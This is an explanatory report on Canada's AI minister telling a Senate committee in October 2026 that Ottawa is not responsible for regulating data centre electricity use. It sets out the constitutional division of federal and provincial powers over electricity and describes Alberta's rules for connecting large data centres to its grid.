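# Who regulates the electricity used by AI data centres in Canada: Evan Solomon's October 2026 statement to the Senate

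## What the minister said and how electricity is run in Canada

On 22 October 2026, Evan Solomon, Canada's Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, told a Senate committee that the federal government is not responsible for regulating the electricity that AI data centres use. An AI data centre is a building that houses computers for training or running AI models, along with their cooling and power equipment. A large one can draw as much electricity as all the homes in a mid-sized city.

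Canada's constitution divides responsibilities between the federal government and ten provincial governments. Electricity is mostly a provincial responsibility, and several provinces own the company that generates nearly all of their power. Solomon's answer therefore follows the usual Canadian understanding of who runs the grid. However, the federal government wants more data centres and helps pay for some of the power plants that could supply them.

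Global News' *Ottawa ‘not responsible’ for regulating AI data centre power use* covered the hearing, where the committee asked Solomon about data centres' power use. The headline quotes only two words of his reply, "not responsible", and paraphrases the rest. This leaves some doubt about how much he was disclaiming, since "power use" could cover every rule on a data centre's electricity or only the decision about how many megawatts it may take from the grid. His testimony earlier in 2026 was more specific.

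### Why a Senate committee was asking

The Senate, the appointed upper house of Parliament, ordered a study of AI on 2 October 2025. The *Order of Reference* (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, 2025) covers data governance and sovereignty, ethics, privacy and safety, and "the risks, benefits and social impact" of the technology. It does not mention electricity, though "impact" is broad enough to include it.

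The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology held six meetings between February and May 2026 and heard 29 witnesses. On 18 June it tabled an interim report, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026), which is mostly about trust, online harms, jobs and the dangers of very advanced AI. The glossary mentions energy as one of the things a data centre needs, and a footnote lists the environmental impact of AI among the issues that other committees might be better placed to examine. One of the report's seven recommendations urges Ottawa to keep investing in "sovereign compute capacity and infrastructure", meaning computing power under Canadian control. That would mean more data centres, but none of the recommendations deals with electricity.

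They had also asked to hear from Solomon. Ottawa had released a new national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, two weeks before the interim report, and the committee wanted him to explain how he would carry it out. Senators had already questioned him about AI once that year. On 14 April the whole chamber sat as a committee, with ten minutes for each senator, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The social affairs committee must submit its final report by 31 December 2026.

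### An answer he had given before

Solomon had taken the same position about a year earlier, around the time of the 2025 federal budget, when he said that provinces would have to determine how much power to allocate to digital infrastructure projects, according to The Logic, a Canadian business and technology publication. He also said that data centres connected to the grid had driven up electricity rates in the United States, and promised, "We're not here to download higher prices on consumers." In Canadian political slang, to "download" a cost is to push it onto someone else. The same article described a federal digital infrastructure strategy that would take account of how much energy and water data centres consume and how their power is generated.

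He went into more detail before two committees of the House of Commons, the elected lower house, in the first week of February 2026. On 2 February Jennifer McKelvie, a member of Parliament from Solomon's Liberal Party, asked him how the government was planning for the extra demand. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research*, he mostly listed projects that others were building. He described QScale, a half-complete, privately financed data centre of about 170 megawatts near Quebec City, which works with the provincial utility Hydro-Québec. He also mentioned the 1.2 gigawatts of grid power that Alberta had released for data centres. The federal spending he listed included $2 billion for new nuclear power at Darlington, Ontario, alongside $1 billion from the province, and $6 million for an AI system that helps Hydro Ottawa, the capital's local distributor,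 predict demand. He added that he had been meeting provincial and territorial governments to learn how much grid capacity they expected to need.

Three days later, Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative from Quebec, questioned Solomon more sharply. Hardy had just met Énergir, a Quebec energy company, and said it was struggling to meet heating needs during that winter's cold spell. He asked who would supply all the new data centres and who would pay if demand pushed prices up. Solomon answered that provinces and their regulators are "in charge of how they allocate energy on the grid". When Hardy pressed him on cost, Solomon said, "The federal government doesn't regulate electricity allocations of megawatts or gigawatts," according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

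That sentence is the closest statement on record to the October answer, but it is narrower. An allocation is a decision about how much grid capacity a customer may have. Regulating "power use" could also include the price of electricity, the emissions from generating it, or conditions a government attaches to a subsidy. Someone could accept everything Solomon said in February and still dispute the October answer, if he meant it as broadly as the headline puts it.

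In the February exchange, Hardy also asked whether Ottawa's plan called for more data centres, and Solomon said it would include "supporting some sovereign data centres, absolutely". He returned several times to ratepayers, the households and businesses whose bills pay for the electricity system. He said the government was "mindful" that the build-out should not happen at their expense, but that this too was a matter for the provinces.

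### How electricity gets to a data centre

Supplying electricity involves three physical steps. Generation produces power at a hydroelectric dam, nuclear station, gas plant or wind farm. Transmission carries it long distances at high voltage. Distribution lowers the voltage and delivers the power to homes and businesses over local lines. Electricity Canada, the national association of the companies that do this work and market the power, submitted *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to the House science committee. Most customers deal only with a distributor. A big data centre often connects directly to the transmission system, as a steel mill or large mine would, because local lines cannot carry enough power for it.

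Utilities own the plants and wires. Two other kinds of body oversee them, and people often confuse the two. A system operator balances the grid by matching supply to demand from moment to moment, and studies whether the system can take on a new customer. A regulator is more like a tribunal. It holds hearings, approves the rates that utilities charge, and decides whether a proposed line or plant may go ahead. Solomon called the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) a "regulator" before both House committees, but the province's regulator is the Alberta Utilities Commission. The error does not affect his point, since both bodies work under Alberta law.

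The arrangement differs from province to province, as the four largest show.

| Province | Who balances the grid | Who regulates utilities | Who generates most of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO) | Ontario Energy Board | Ontario Power Generation, which the province owns, and private companies such as Bruce Power |
| Quebec | Hydro-Québec | Régie de l'énergie | Hydro-Québec, which the province owns |
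| British Columbia | BC Hydro | British Columbia Utilities Commission | BC Hydro, which the province owns |
| Alberta | AESO | Alberta Utilities Commission | Competing companies, mostly private |

In Quebec and British Columbia, a developer who wants power for a data centre deals with a company owned by the provincial government. In Alberta, the developer deals with an independent operator and a competitive market. None of the bodies in the table is federal. The federal government has an energy regulator, but the regulator's work on electricity concerns exports and power lines that cross the US border.

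The request takes much the same form everywhere. The developer names a site, a date and a number of megawatts. The operator or utility then models the grid with the new load added (a load is a customer's demand on the grid, or the customer itself). It checks whether the lines, substations and available generation would still be sufficient in the worst hour of the year, which in most of Canada is on a very cold winter morning or evening. If they would not be, someone has to build more capacity first, or the data centre has to wait, accept a smaller connection or agree to use less power when the grid is strained. Solomon was describing this work when he spoke of provinces allocating megawatts.

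A developer can also avoid the queue by building a power plant beside the data centre. Solomon called this approach "behind the fence", or "BYOP: Bring your own power". He told the ethics committee that some would encourage companies to do it, though "not through the federal government".

### How much power is at stake

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which something uses or produces electricity, much as litres per minute measure the flow from a tap. One thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). The amount of electricity used over time is measured in megawatt-hours, so a 100 MW data centre running at full power for a day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours. A household that uses 11,000 kilowatt-hours in a year draws about 1.25 kilowatts on average, so one megawatt matches the average draw of roughly 800 such homes. QScale's 170 MW, once the whole site is running, would equal the average draw of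 about 135,000 homes. Homes use far more than their average on a cold evening, while a data centre's demand is fairly steady all year. This makes the data centre easier to plan for, but it also means its demand continues when the grid is at its peak.

Solomon told the ethics committee that AI might account for 2% of Canada's energy needs, a figure he credited to "some experts". In September 2025, Canada had about 1.4 GW of data centre capacity in operation, counting data centres of every kind. Running at full capacity all year, they would use about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity, or about 2% of the more than 600 terawatt-hours Canada generates annually. The figure is therefore reasonable as an upper limit on the share of electricity used by all data centres. It is too high for AI alone, and much too high as a share of all energy, which includes petrol and heating gas.

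Politicians' forecasts are less reliable. Hardy told the committee that energy demand was rising by about 30% a year, mainly because of data centres, and would double by 2030. These figures are inconsistent, because demand growing by 30% a year would double in less than three years. Neither is believable for Canada's total electricity demand. If they are applied to data centres alone, a doubling would take the 1.4 GW fleet to 2.8 GW by 2030, while five years of 30% growth would take it to about 5.2 GW.

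The lower figure now depends mostly on decisions already made. Besides Alberta's 1.2 GW, Solomon said that British Columbia had just released about 300 MW of grid power. If data centres use all of it, those two decisions alone will more than double Canada's data centre capacity, without counting Ontario, Quebec or sites that supply their own power. Some of that growth may never happen, since developers routinely ask for more capacity than they end up using.

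A national percentage also does not show where the load falls. Alberta's peak demand is about 12 GW, so 1.2 GW is about a tenth of it. Electricity does not move freely across Canada because the links between neighbouring provinces are often weaker than those to the United States, so a surplus in Quebec is of little use to a data centre outside Calgary. For people paying electricity bills, the load's share of their own province's grid matters much more than the national figure of 2%.

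### What "responsible for regulating" can mean

Much of the disagreement over Solomon's answer comes from the word "responsible", which can mean having legal authority, influencing how much electricity there is, or being politically accountable for encouraging the demand.

Legal authority, the sense closest to the minister's words, concerns whether Parliament could pass a statute, or a federal body issue an order, that told a data centre how much power it may take and on what terms. Independent analysts support the core of his claim. *Canada’s AI and electricity strategies can—and should—be mutually reinforcing*, by the Canadian Climate Institute, a policy research group, places grid connection and rate design "squarely in provincial jurisdiction". It finds that Ottawa has little influence over power lines apart from transmission between provinces. This support is especially useful because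 the institute wants federal AI and electricity policy to support each other and treats provincial control over these tools as a complication. Its statement does not settle who controls a power plant's emissions, which matters once data centres start to build their own plants.

Solomon's own testimony shows that the federal government is fairly active in expanding the electricity supply. He cited the $2 billion for Darlington to explain and promote Ottawa's part in building out the grid, and he told the ethics committee that the government was investing in new grids through its Major Projects Office, which exists to speed up large infrastructure. These investments are not regulation. Federal money at Darlington adds to Ontario's supply, but Ontario's institutions still decide who connects and at what price. Ottawa may be "not responsible," but its spending can still shape provincial decisions,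 because a province with more power available can approve more data centres.

Political responsibility is the hardest to pin down because no statute defines it. Ottawa is encouraging data centre construction, and Solomon has described the government as keen to attract more investment, according to *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* (Hemmadi, 2026). In September 2026, 23 companies and other signatories endorsed a set of federal data centre principles, which include a promise not to shift electricity costs to Canadians. MobileSyrup reported that Solomon acknowledged Ottawa lacks the jurisdiction to enforce the principles. A critic can fairly say that a government that recruits large new customers for the grid should answer for their effects on it, whoever signs the connection agreement.

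The reply is that the provinces are not being pushed. Alberta was aiming for $100 billion of data centre investment over five years, according to The Logic, and had proposed a levy on large new facilities that connect to its grid. It was pursuing the industry for its own reasons and setting its own terms. A province that did not want the load could decline to connect it, and its voters would know who was responsible for their bills. The strength of this reply depends on how free the provinces are to refuse. It is strong in Alberta, which sought the investment, but would be weaker wherever Ottawa had chosen the project, put money into it and announced it before the province had found the power.

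## How to tell which government has legal authority

A Canadian law is valid only if its subject belongs to the government that passed it. The Constitution Act, 1867 lists most federal subjects in section 91 and most provincial subjects in sections 92 and 92A. Electricity appears by name only in section 92A, added in 1982, and data centres do not appear at all. Courts therefore have to decide which existing category a new law fits, and they have a settled method for doing so.

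### The test courts use

Judges first work out what a law is really about, which lawyers call its "pith and substance". They determine its purpose from the text, the preamble and the record of parliamentary debate, and they consider both the duties it creates and its practical effects. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023), they must describe the law's subject as precisely as the law allows before they consult the constitution's lists of federal and provincial powers. This description can affect which government has authority. For example, a federal limit on a gas plant's carbon dioxide could be a law about pollution or about how a province generates its power.

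Next, the judges match that description to a listed power. They presume the law is valid, and whoever challenges it has to show otherwise. A law can have large side effects on the other government's subjects and still be valid, as long as those effects are secondary to its purpose. As the law professor Martin Olszynski explains in *Federal legislative authority in relation to oil and gas development in Canada* (2025), Parliament could not write effective copyright law without affecting property, which is a provincial subject.

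The federal and provincial governments can sometimes regulate the same activity for different purposes, which lawyers call a "double aspect". A province decides whether and how a company may dig a mine, but the company also needs a federal permit if the mine puts fish habitat at risk, because fisheries are a federal subject. The Supreme Court has warned against reading too much into this idea, since each government still needs its own constitutional power to pass its law.

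If two valid laws conflict, the federal one prevails under a rule called paramountcy. Laws conflict when nobody can obey both, or when the provincial law defeats the purpose of the federal one. A federal minimum standard and a stricter provincial standard can usually both apply. Paramountcy matters only after both laws are found valid, so a federal order to connect a data centre would override a province's refusal only if Parliament had the power to make such an order.

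### What belongs to the provinces

Section 92A came out of a dispute over oil. After oil prices jumped in 1973, Saskatchewan tried to keep more of the profit from its resources. The Supreme Court struck down its new charge on oil, and then its production quotas for potash, a mineral used in fertilizer. Bankes and Leach's *Preparing for a Mid-Life Crisis* describes how these defeats added to provincial demands for a constitutional amendment. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Natural Resources* (2019), provinces also feared the same reasoning could apply to electricity, because grids often cross provincial borders and Canada regularly sells power to the United States.

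The amendment gave each province exclusive authority over the "development, conservation and management" of sites and facilities that generate electricity. The official text is in the Department of Justice Canada's *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*. A province may also tax its power plants and make laws about the electricity it sends to other provinces, as long as it does not discriminate against them on price or supply. Parliament can also make laws about electricity sent between provinces, and federal law prevails if the two conflict. Governments at first relied on section 92A to defend provincial laws. Bankes and Leach found that provinces have more recently used it to challenge federal laws on climate and the environment.

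Section 92A covers only the generation and production of electricity, but a data centre consumes it. The section does not obviously cover a decision to connect a customer or the price that customer pays. Authority over these seems to rest mainly on two broader items in section 92. "Local Works and Undertakings" covers the lines and substations inside a province and the companies that run them. "Property and Civil Rights" covers contracts and most regulation of business, including the terms on which a utility sells power.

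That division is an inference from the text, and lawyers are often less precise. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Building Canada’s Electricity Infrastructure* attributes provincial control of generation, transmission and distribution to the provinces' authority over the "development, conservation and management of electricity". The difference rarely affects the result, since all of these powers are provincial. Olszynski notes that commentators have questioned whether section 92A(1), the part that covers power plants, added anything to the powers the provinces already had. Section 92A(1) applies most directly to a data centre that builds its own power plant, because the developer then generates electricity as well as using it.

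These powers explain why the Canadian Climate Institute considers the main policy tools provincial. A province can use its connection rules and rates to push a data centre to invest in the public grid or to use less power when demand peaks. The institute describes three kinds of federal tool that could encourage provinces and companies to do this: conditions on federal money, climate rules such as carbon pricing, and disclosure requirements. These tools would not let the federal government decide who connects to the grid.

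### What belongs to Parliament

Parliament has no general power over electricity, but several of its other powers touch on it.

Works that connect provinces or extend beyond a province's borders, such as interprovincial pipelines, fall under federal authority. That authority covers all aspects of a project, including its economic, social and environmental effects. Parliament can also bring a work entirely within one province under its authority by declaring it to be "for the general Advantage of Canada". It has used this declaratory power at least 472 times, mostly for local railways, but very rarely in recent decades.

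Nuclear energy became a federal subject partly because Parliament declared nuclear facilities to be for the general advantage of Canada in 1946. Lexpert's *Authority for electricity regulation* lists nuclear power as a federal responsibility. In 1993 the Supreme Court confirmed federal authority over labour relations at Ontario's nuclear stations, and held that section 92A had not taken away this declaratory power. A new reactor at Darlington therefore needs a federal safety licence.

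Courts have read the federal power over "trade and commerce" narrowly to protect provincial control over local business, although the wording seems broad enough to cover the sale of electricity. The power has two branches. One covers trade across provincial and national borders, and the other, general branch covers only matters that the provinces could not regulate alone or together. When judges apply the general branch, they ask whether a law concerns trade as a whole or a single industry, which is an obvious difficulty for a law about data centres.

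Parliament's criminal law power covers more than crimes in the everyday sense. A law falls under this power if it prohibits something, attaches a penalty and serves a criminal law purpose, such as protecting health or the environment. Parliament has used the power to control pollution.

Finally, section 91 allows Parliament to make laws for the "Peace, Order, and good Government of Canada" on subjects outside provincial authority. Courts have limited this power to two situations. In an emergency, Parliament can act broadly but only temporarily. Otherwise, it must show that a subject is a "national concern". It needs evidence that the subject matters to the whole country. The subject must also be distinct from anything the provinces control, and judges pay particular attention to whether the provinces are unable to deal with it themselves. Even if the subject meets these requirements, courts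 weigh the federal interest against the loss of provincial authority.

### What the federal energy regulator does

The Canada Energy Regulator's electricity work is mostly at the US border. A company needs the regulator's authorization to export electricity. Before granting it, the regulator considers the effect on other provinces and whether Canadian buyers have had fair access to the power. Provincially owned utilities generally still decide how much to sell. The regulator does not control imports.

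The federal government also regulates 86 international power lines, according to the Canada Energy Regulator's *Market Snapshot* (2025). Most are short, running from the last substation in Canada to the border, and 45 are under four kilometres long. But in most cases the regulator issues a permit and then hands oversight to an authority the province has chosen.

The constitution gives the federal government authority over works that connect provinces. The Canada Energy Regulator's mandate includes interprovincial power lines that the federal government has designated, according to the regulator's *Electricity* page. In practice, however, the provinces regulate these lines. The federal regulator also has no power to operate a line or set its charges after construction, according to *Interprovincial cooperation and energy reliability*, an article in Energy Regulation Quarterly. The article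 gives the example of the link between British Columbia and Alberta, where the Alberta Electric System Operator decides how much of the line's capacity is available. The operator makes these decisions under Alberta law, even though they affect the whole western grid.

The federal government therefore has more authority over electricity than it uses. It could oversee interprovincial power lines much more closely than it does, but that would still fall short of regulating the customers at either end.

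### Three Supreme Court rulings

*R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997) opened the way for federal pollution rules. Federal prosecutors had charged Quebec's provincially owned electricity utility under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, alleging that in 1990 it dumped PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment, into a river. The utility argued that Parliament had no power to make the rules it was accused of breaking, and three Quebec courts agreed. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed them by five votes to four. The majority held that protecting the environment was a legitimate purpose of criminal law, and that the Act pursued it by prohibiting specific dangerous substances and punishing anyone who broke the rules.

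The four dissenting judges agreed about the Act's purpose but considered its form regulation rather than criminal law. The Act did not say what was forbidden, but let federal ministers choose the substances and write the conditions for releasing them. The disagreement matters for any detailed federal rule about power plants because such a rule is bound to include limits, exemptions and dates.

Later decisions have favoured the majority's view. Ottawa listed greenhouse gases as toxic substances in 2005, and in 2016 the Federal Court of Appeal accepted that fighting climate change is a proper use of criminal law. Olszynski argues that the federal Clean Electricity Regulations, which limit carbon dioxide from power plants, would survive for the same reason, because they prohibit emissions above a certain level and affect electricity generation only incidentally. The argument is persuasive for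 plants that burn gas but harder to apply to electricity use, because drawing power from a grid is not in itself harmful. In Quebec, where almost all the power is hydroelectric, it also causes very few emissions.

In *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada considered when a problem is national enough for Parliament to act. The federal law put a price on emissions in provinces whose own pricing was too weak. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged it through references, in which a government asks a court for its opinion on a legal question. Six of the nine judges upheld the law under the national concern doctrine. They stressed that climate change causes harm across provincial borders and that the doctrine has strict limits.

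The result depended on how the majority described the law. As Bankes, Leach and Olszynski explain in *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test*, the majority could have described it as regulating greenhouse gas emissions, setting minimum national standards for reducing them, or setting minimum national standards for the price of emitting them. Chief Justice Richard Wagner chose the narrowest description, the minimum price. The law made emissions more expensive without dictating how companies ran their operations. A federal rule that dictated when a data centre ran its computers, or how many it installed, would be much more intrusive.

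The reasoning about harm is also hard to apply to data centres. If one province does nothing about emissions, the whole country suffers, but if it connects too many data centres, most of the cost falls on its own ratepayers. Some effects would spread through exports and shared lines, but they seem too small and variable to make data centre demand a matter of national concern. No court has decided the point.

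The 2023 Supreme Court ruling on impact assessment set the clearest limit on federal authority. Parliament had created a process in which federal decision-makers weighed a wide range of a major project's environmental, health, social and economic effects, then decided whether its harmful effects within federal jurisdiction were in the public interest. Alberta asked its Court of Appeal whether this was constitutional, and the case went on to the Supreme Court, where five of seven judges held that most of the scheme was not. They found that officials had to consider such broad factors that they could end up judging the project as a whole, including parts that only a province may regulate. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the entire scheme and trusted officials to apply it within constitutional limits.

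The majority warned against imagining an "enclave of exclusivity" around provincial projects, and said that Parliament could still regulate their effects on federal subjects such as fisheries. But it rejected federal laws that regulate a provincial activity itself. By this reasoning, Ottawa could protect fish in the river that supplies a data centre's cooling water, but could not decide whether the data centre should exist or how much electricity it should get. Parliament amended the impact assessment law in 2024 to focus it more closely on federal effects.

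### Four imagined federal laws

These rulings make it possible to predict how courts would treat federal laws aimed at data centres. The four laws below are hypothetical, and the predictions are inferences from the cases.

If Parliament prohibited any data centre from drawing more than 100 MW from a provincial grid, courts would probably strike down the law because it would regulate the supply of electricity to local businesses, which the provinces control. Government lawyers could present it as criminal law, since it would contain a prohibition and a penalty, but they would struggle to identify the harm, because the cap would apply to a data centre running on hydroelectricity but not to a steel mill using the same amount of coal power. The national concern argument would also be weak, because any province can set such a cap itself. Parliament's best chance would be a temporary cap under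 its emergency power during a severe national shortage.

An efficiency standard for servers, the computers that fill a data centre, would have a much better chance. The Energy Efficiency Act of 1992 already bars dealers from importing energy-using products, or shipping them between provinces for sale, unless the products meet federal standards. The Act applies when goods cross a border, where Parliament's trade power is strongest, and a standard for servers could work the same way. It would cover most new equipment, since Canadian data centres buy most of their servers from abroad.

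The standard would not cover a server built and sold within Ontario. A rule about the efficiency of the whole building, including its cooling, would be harder to defend because it would govern how a local facility operates. More efficient servers also might not reduce a data centre's electricity use, since a company with a 100 MW connection could use them to do more computing with the same power.

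A federal duty to report electricity use would probably also be constitutional, because section 91 gives Parliament authority over "the Census and Statistics". Statistics Canada, the federal statistics agency, can already require businesses to answer surveys. The Canadian Climate Institute has proposed to go further, with a national reporting standard covering data centres' emissions, their claims to use clean power, and the electricity they generate on site. It says this would cost little and make other federal policies more credible.

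Ottawa's legal authority would depend on how it used the answers. The Statistics Act generally prevents Statistics Canada from publishing figures that identify a particular business, so a public register of each data centre's electricity use would need another legal basis. Federal environmental law provides one for emissions. Whether it also covers electricity use alone is less certain, though the government could argue that it needs those figures to estimate emissions. Courts would be more suspicious if a data centre needed federal approval of its report before opening, because the law would then look like a licensing system.

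The last hypothetical law would require data centres across Canada to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause. It would probably be unconstitutional, because it would set the terms on which local utilities serve their customers, which is close to the core of provincial authority. The general trade power would not help, because the law would target one industry and every province can write its own rule. Parliament could more easily set the charges on a line that crosses a provincial border. Within a province, it would have to rely on persuasion or attach conditions to federal money.

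### The case for a larger federal role

The best argument for wider federal authority is that provincial grids connect with one another and with the United States, which the Centre for Constitutional Studies observes can bring the whole undertaking under federal jurisdiction. A precedent is the 1989 case in which the Supreme Court held that Alberta's provincially owned telephone company was a federal undertaking, although it operated inside the province, because it was part of a system that carried calls across the country. If a provincial grid is similar, Parliament could regulate all of it, including who connects and what they pay.

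In *Off the Grid*, the energy lawyer Ian Blue proposed that the federal National Energy Board, the Canada Energy Regulator's predecessor, control access to provincial transmission systems and be able to order provincial utilities to build new facilities. He wanted a national electricity system that made it easier to sell power between provinces and to the United States. A regulator with those powers could directly influence whether a province had enough transmission for a large data centre.

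The reply is that Ottawa has power over lines between provinces but not over the grids they connect. *Lost in Transmission* (van de Biezenbos, 2022) sets out the constitutional basis for federal authority over interprovincial lines, as part of a plan for a national net zero electricity system. It also argues that constitutional limits on that authority would keep provincial grids under provincial control, even though the plan depends on Ottawa doing more than it does now.

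There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison with telephones. A telephone company exists to connect its customers to people everywhere, whereas a provincial utility mostly serves its own province and often has only weak links to its neighbours. The constitution also explicitly gives provinces authority over electricity generation, but not over telephones. These are inferences, and a court could disagree if provinces built much stronger links and began to run their grids as one. For now, the reply seems convincing on connections and prices, but weaker on the transmission lines between provinces.

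Most data centres are probably under provincial jurisdiction, because they rely on other companies' networks to carry their data. A federal lawyer could also argue that the data centre itself, rather than the grid, is federal because it serves customers across Canada over telecommunications networks, which Parliament regulates. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about freight in 2009, when it held that a company that arranged shipments across the country, but hired others to carry them between provinces, remained under provincial jurisdiction.

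The remaining option is the declaratory power, which would avoid most of these arguments. Parliament could declare a particular data centre, and perhaps the substation that serves it, to be for the general advantage of Canada. Olszynski says the limits on this power are mainly political rather than legal. The politics would be difficult because Ottawa would be taking over a local project against the province's wishes while still relying on the province's grid to power it.

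## How provinces decide which data centres may connect

Unless Parliament takes over a project in that way, a developer who wants grid power for a data centre has to get it from a province. Provincial utilities and system operators used to treat these requests mainly as engineering problems, and they connected the customer if the lines and power plants could carry the new load. Since 2023, five provinces have adopted or drafted rules for choosing among large customers, and most of the recent rules apply specifically to data centres.

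### Why the usual queue stopped working

The application and the grid study are the first two of five steps in a normal connection. The developer and the utility then settle what upgrades the grid needs, and the developer signs a contract for a fixed number of megawatts. Finally, the operator energises the site, often in stages as the building fills with computers. The names vary by province. Alberta calls the application a "system access service request", and Ontario calls the study a "system impact assessment". An Ontario developer also has to register with the IESO, even if it only consumes power, according to Mondaq's *Data centre regulation in Ontario*.

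Utilities have traditionally taken requests in order of arrival, which works well when each one is small compared with the grid's spare capacity. On a grid that can spare 1,200 MW, the first company in line might ask for 1,000 MW with neither land nor a customer, and the second might ask for 300 MW with both. Engineers must study the second project as if the first were already running, so they find the grid 100 MW short and tell the second company to wait or pay for upgrades. If the first company then drops out, the engineers have to redo the study. Because earlier requests get priority and a place in line costs little, developers have good reason to apply early and ask for more than they need.

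Alberta received requests to connect data centres faster than it could study them. Requests rose from 200 MW in early 2024 to 11,879 MW a year later, according to Mondaq's *How are provincial energy regulators and operators navigating increasing demand*. By September 2025, companies had proposed 33 projects totalling more than 20,000 MW. They had offered to build only about 4,000 MW of their own generation, Snyder reported in *Alberta doesn’t have the electricity to power its AI data dreams* (2025). Even with all of that built, the remaining 16,000 MW would exceed the province's peak demand.

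The total has barely changed since. It was about 20,600 MW in September 2026, according to Lees and Kennedy's *Data Centre West 2026* (2026). Most of these projects will probably never be built, so the queue is a poor forecast of demand. The queue is still a serious problem for the operator, which cannot tell in advance which applicants will go ahead.

### Alberta's first 1,200 MW

Alberta's system operator, AESO, began by capping new large connections in June 2025 at 1,200 MW in total until it could design a more permanent approach. The cap applied to data centres requesting at least 75 MW. Fifteen projects from five developers qualified, and their requests totalled 4,800 MW, according to AESO (2025).

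AESO divided the power in proportion to each developer's qualified megawatts, giving each one megawatt for every four requested. Mondaq's *Alberta faces a surge in AI data centre power demand* explains that anyone who accepted a share could also receive part of what others declined. This proportional split was fair but not very practical, because a company that has designed and financed a 400 MW data centre may have no use for a 100 MW connection. AESO therefore let developers trade their shares before finalizing them.

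Two projects received all the available capacity. AESO's *Large Load Projects* lists 970 MW for GLDC and 230 MW for the first phase of the Keephills data centre. GLDC is the Greenlight development northeast of Edmonton, which will supply a data centre for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Capital Power, an Edmonton generating company, complained that it could not find a data centre partner for its Genesee gas plant because the cap was so low. AESO moved all other requests, including any for more power from those two projects, into a second phase.

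### Tethered and bridged data centres

The second phase needed a new law, Alberta's Bill 8, which received royal assent on 11 December 2025. It lets the responsible minister define classes of data centre, regulate their access to the grid and decide how they must cut their demand in a shortage. The minister can also exempt them from parts of the province's main electricity statute, according to Ignasiak, Kennedy and colleagues' *Alberta Advances Regulatory Changes to Facilitate Data Centre Development* (2026). The law firm BLG says in *Data centre regulation in Alberta* that this entrusts data centre connections to the executive branch. Cabinet ministers and AESO can now change the rules quickly, without returning to the legislature.

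The government used these powers on 9 June 2026 to issue the Data Centre Regulation, which applies to any data centre that would draw 75 MW or more directly from the transmission system. AESO had noticed a growing number of applications just below 75 MW. The regulation allows AESO to count neighbouring or commonly owned facilities as one, and to lower the threshold if reliability requires it. The fullest account is *Alberta's BYOG Framework* (2026), by Kennedy, Ignasiak and colleagues. BYOG stands for "bring your own generation", the province's term for bring your own power.

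A "tethered" data centre is one whose developer has committed enough generation or storage to match its maximum demand. The power plant can be anywhere in Alberta, belong to a different company and sell its electricity into the common market, as long as AESO has linked the two applications. Existing plants can qualify if they are expanding or if AESO declares them underused. That exception could get data centres connected sooner, but it adds no new power plants and uses up spare capacity that other customers might have relied on when supply is tight.

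Tethered projects go ahead of untethered ones in the connection process, but their grid supply depends on their power plant. The data centre normally cannot draw power until the plant has its own grid service, and its approved demand cannot exceed the plant's capacity. A 100 MW data centre with 60 MW of generation ready would be limited to 60 MW. If the plant is delayed or cancelled, AESO can delay or cancel the data centre's connection too. In August 2026, the Alberta Utilities Commission refused a gas plant meant to power a huge data centre complex near the town of Olds, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alberta Utilities Commission rejects power plant for Olds, Alta., data centre plan* (2026).

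Since a data centre is often quicker to build than a power plant, the regulation also allows "bridging", in which a tethered data centre draws on the grid for up to three years while its plant is unfinished. The commission must approve the plant first. AESO has proposed limiting all bridged demand to 1,600 MW. *Connecting Data Centres to the Grid* (Slipp, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Blakes, describes this amount as already allocated, but Kennedy and colleagues call it a proposal, which fits better with AESO's draft. *Alberta to free up a huge amount of power* (Potkins, 2026) reports that, under the draft, developers would earn larger shares of the 1,600 MW by applying for a power plant, getting it approved and starting construction.

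If AESO accepts the full 1,600 MW, and all of it comes into use along with the earlier 1,200 MW, data centres could draw 2,800 MW from the grid before their new plants supply anything. That is more than a fifth of Alberta's recent peak demand of about 13,000 MW, which explains why the rules for a shortage are strict.

### Who loses power first

When AESO expects a supply shortage, bridged data centres must cut their demand first. If that is not enough, all other large data centres, including those running their own power plants, must cut back before homes and other businesses do.

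That last rule seems reasonable even for a company that has paid for a plant, because plants break down and need maintenance. Kari Hyde, an electricity expert at the Pembina Institute, a clean energy think tank in Calgary, told Snyder that operators of data centres with their own generation still want the grid as a backup. In her view, speeding up these projects does not solve the grid's problem. She is right that a tethered data centre can add to a shortage if its plant fails on a cold evening. The order of cuts limits the harm to other customers only if the data centre can reduce its load quickly when AESO tells it to.

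Developers may find this hard to accept. Many aim for "five nines" reliability, which means having power 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. Kennedy and colleagues expect these companies to need backup supply. Slipp and colleagues note that the rules depart from open access, the principle in most provinces that the grid serves customers on broadly equal terms. Alberta has removed the Alberta Utilities Commission's usual test of whether new market rules support fair, efficient and open competition. This gives AESO more room to protect reliability but makes the rules harder for existing market participants to challenge.

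### How AESO plans to screen projects

AESO's proposed process is also meant to screen out speculative projects. Developers would have to show that they control the site and have confirmed its municipal zoning. AESO would then score them on their credit rating, experience, equipment orders and other signs of readiness. Data centre developers would pay a deposit of $15,000 per megawatt requested before AESO studied the project's effect on power flows, refundable when the contract is signed. If everyone in the 20,600 MW queue paid, the deposits would total about $309 million, though many applicants would presumably request less power or leave the queue.

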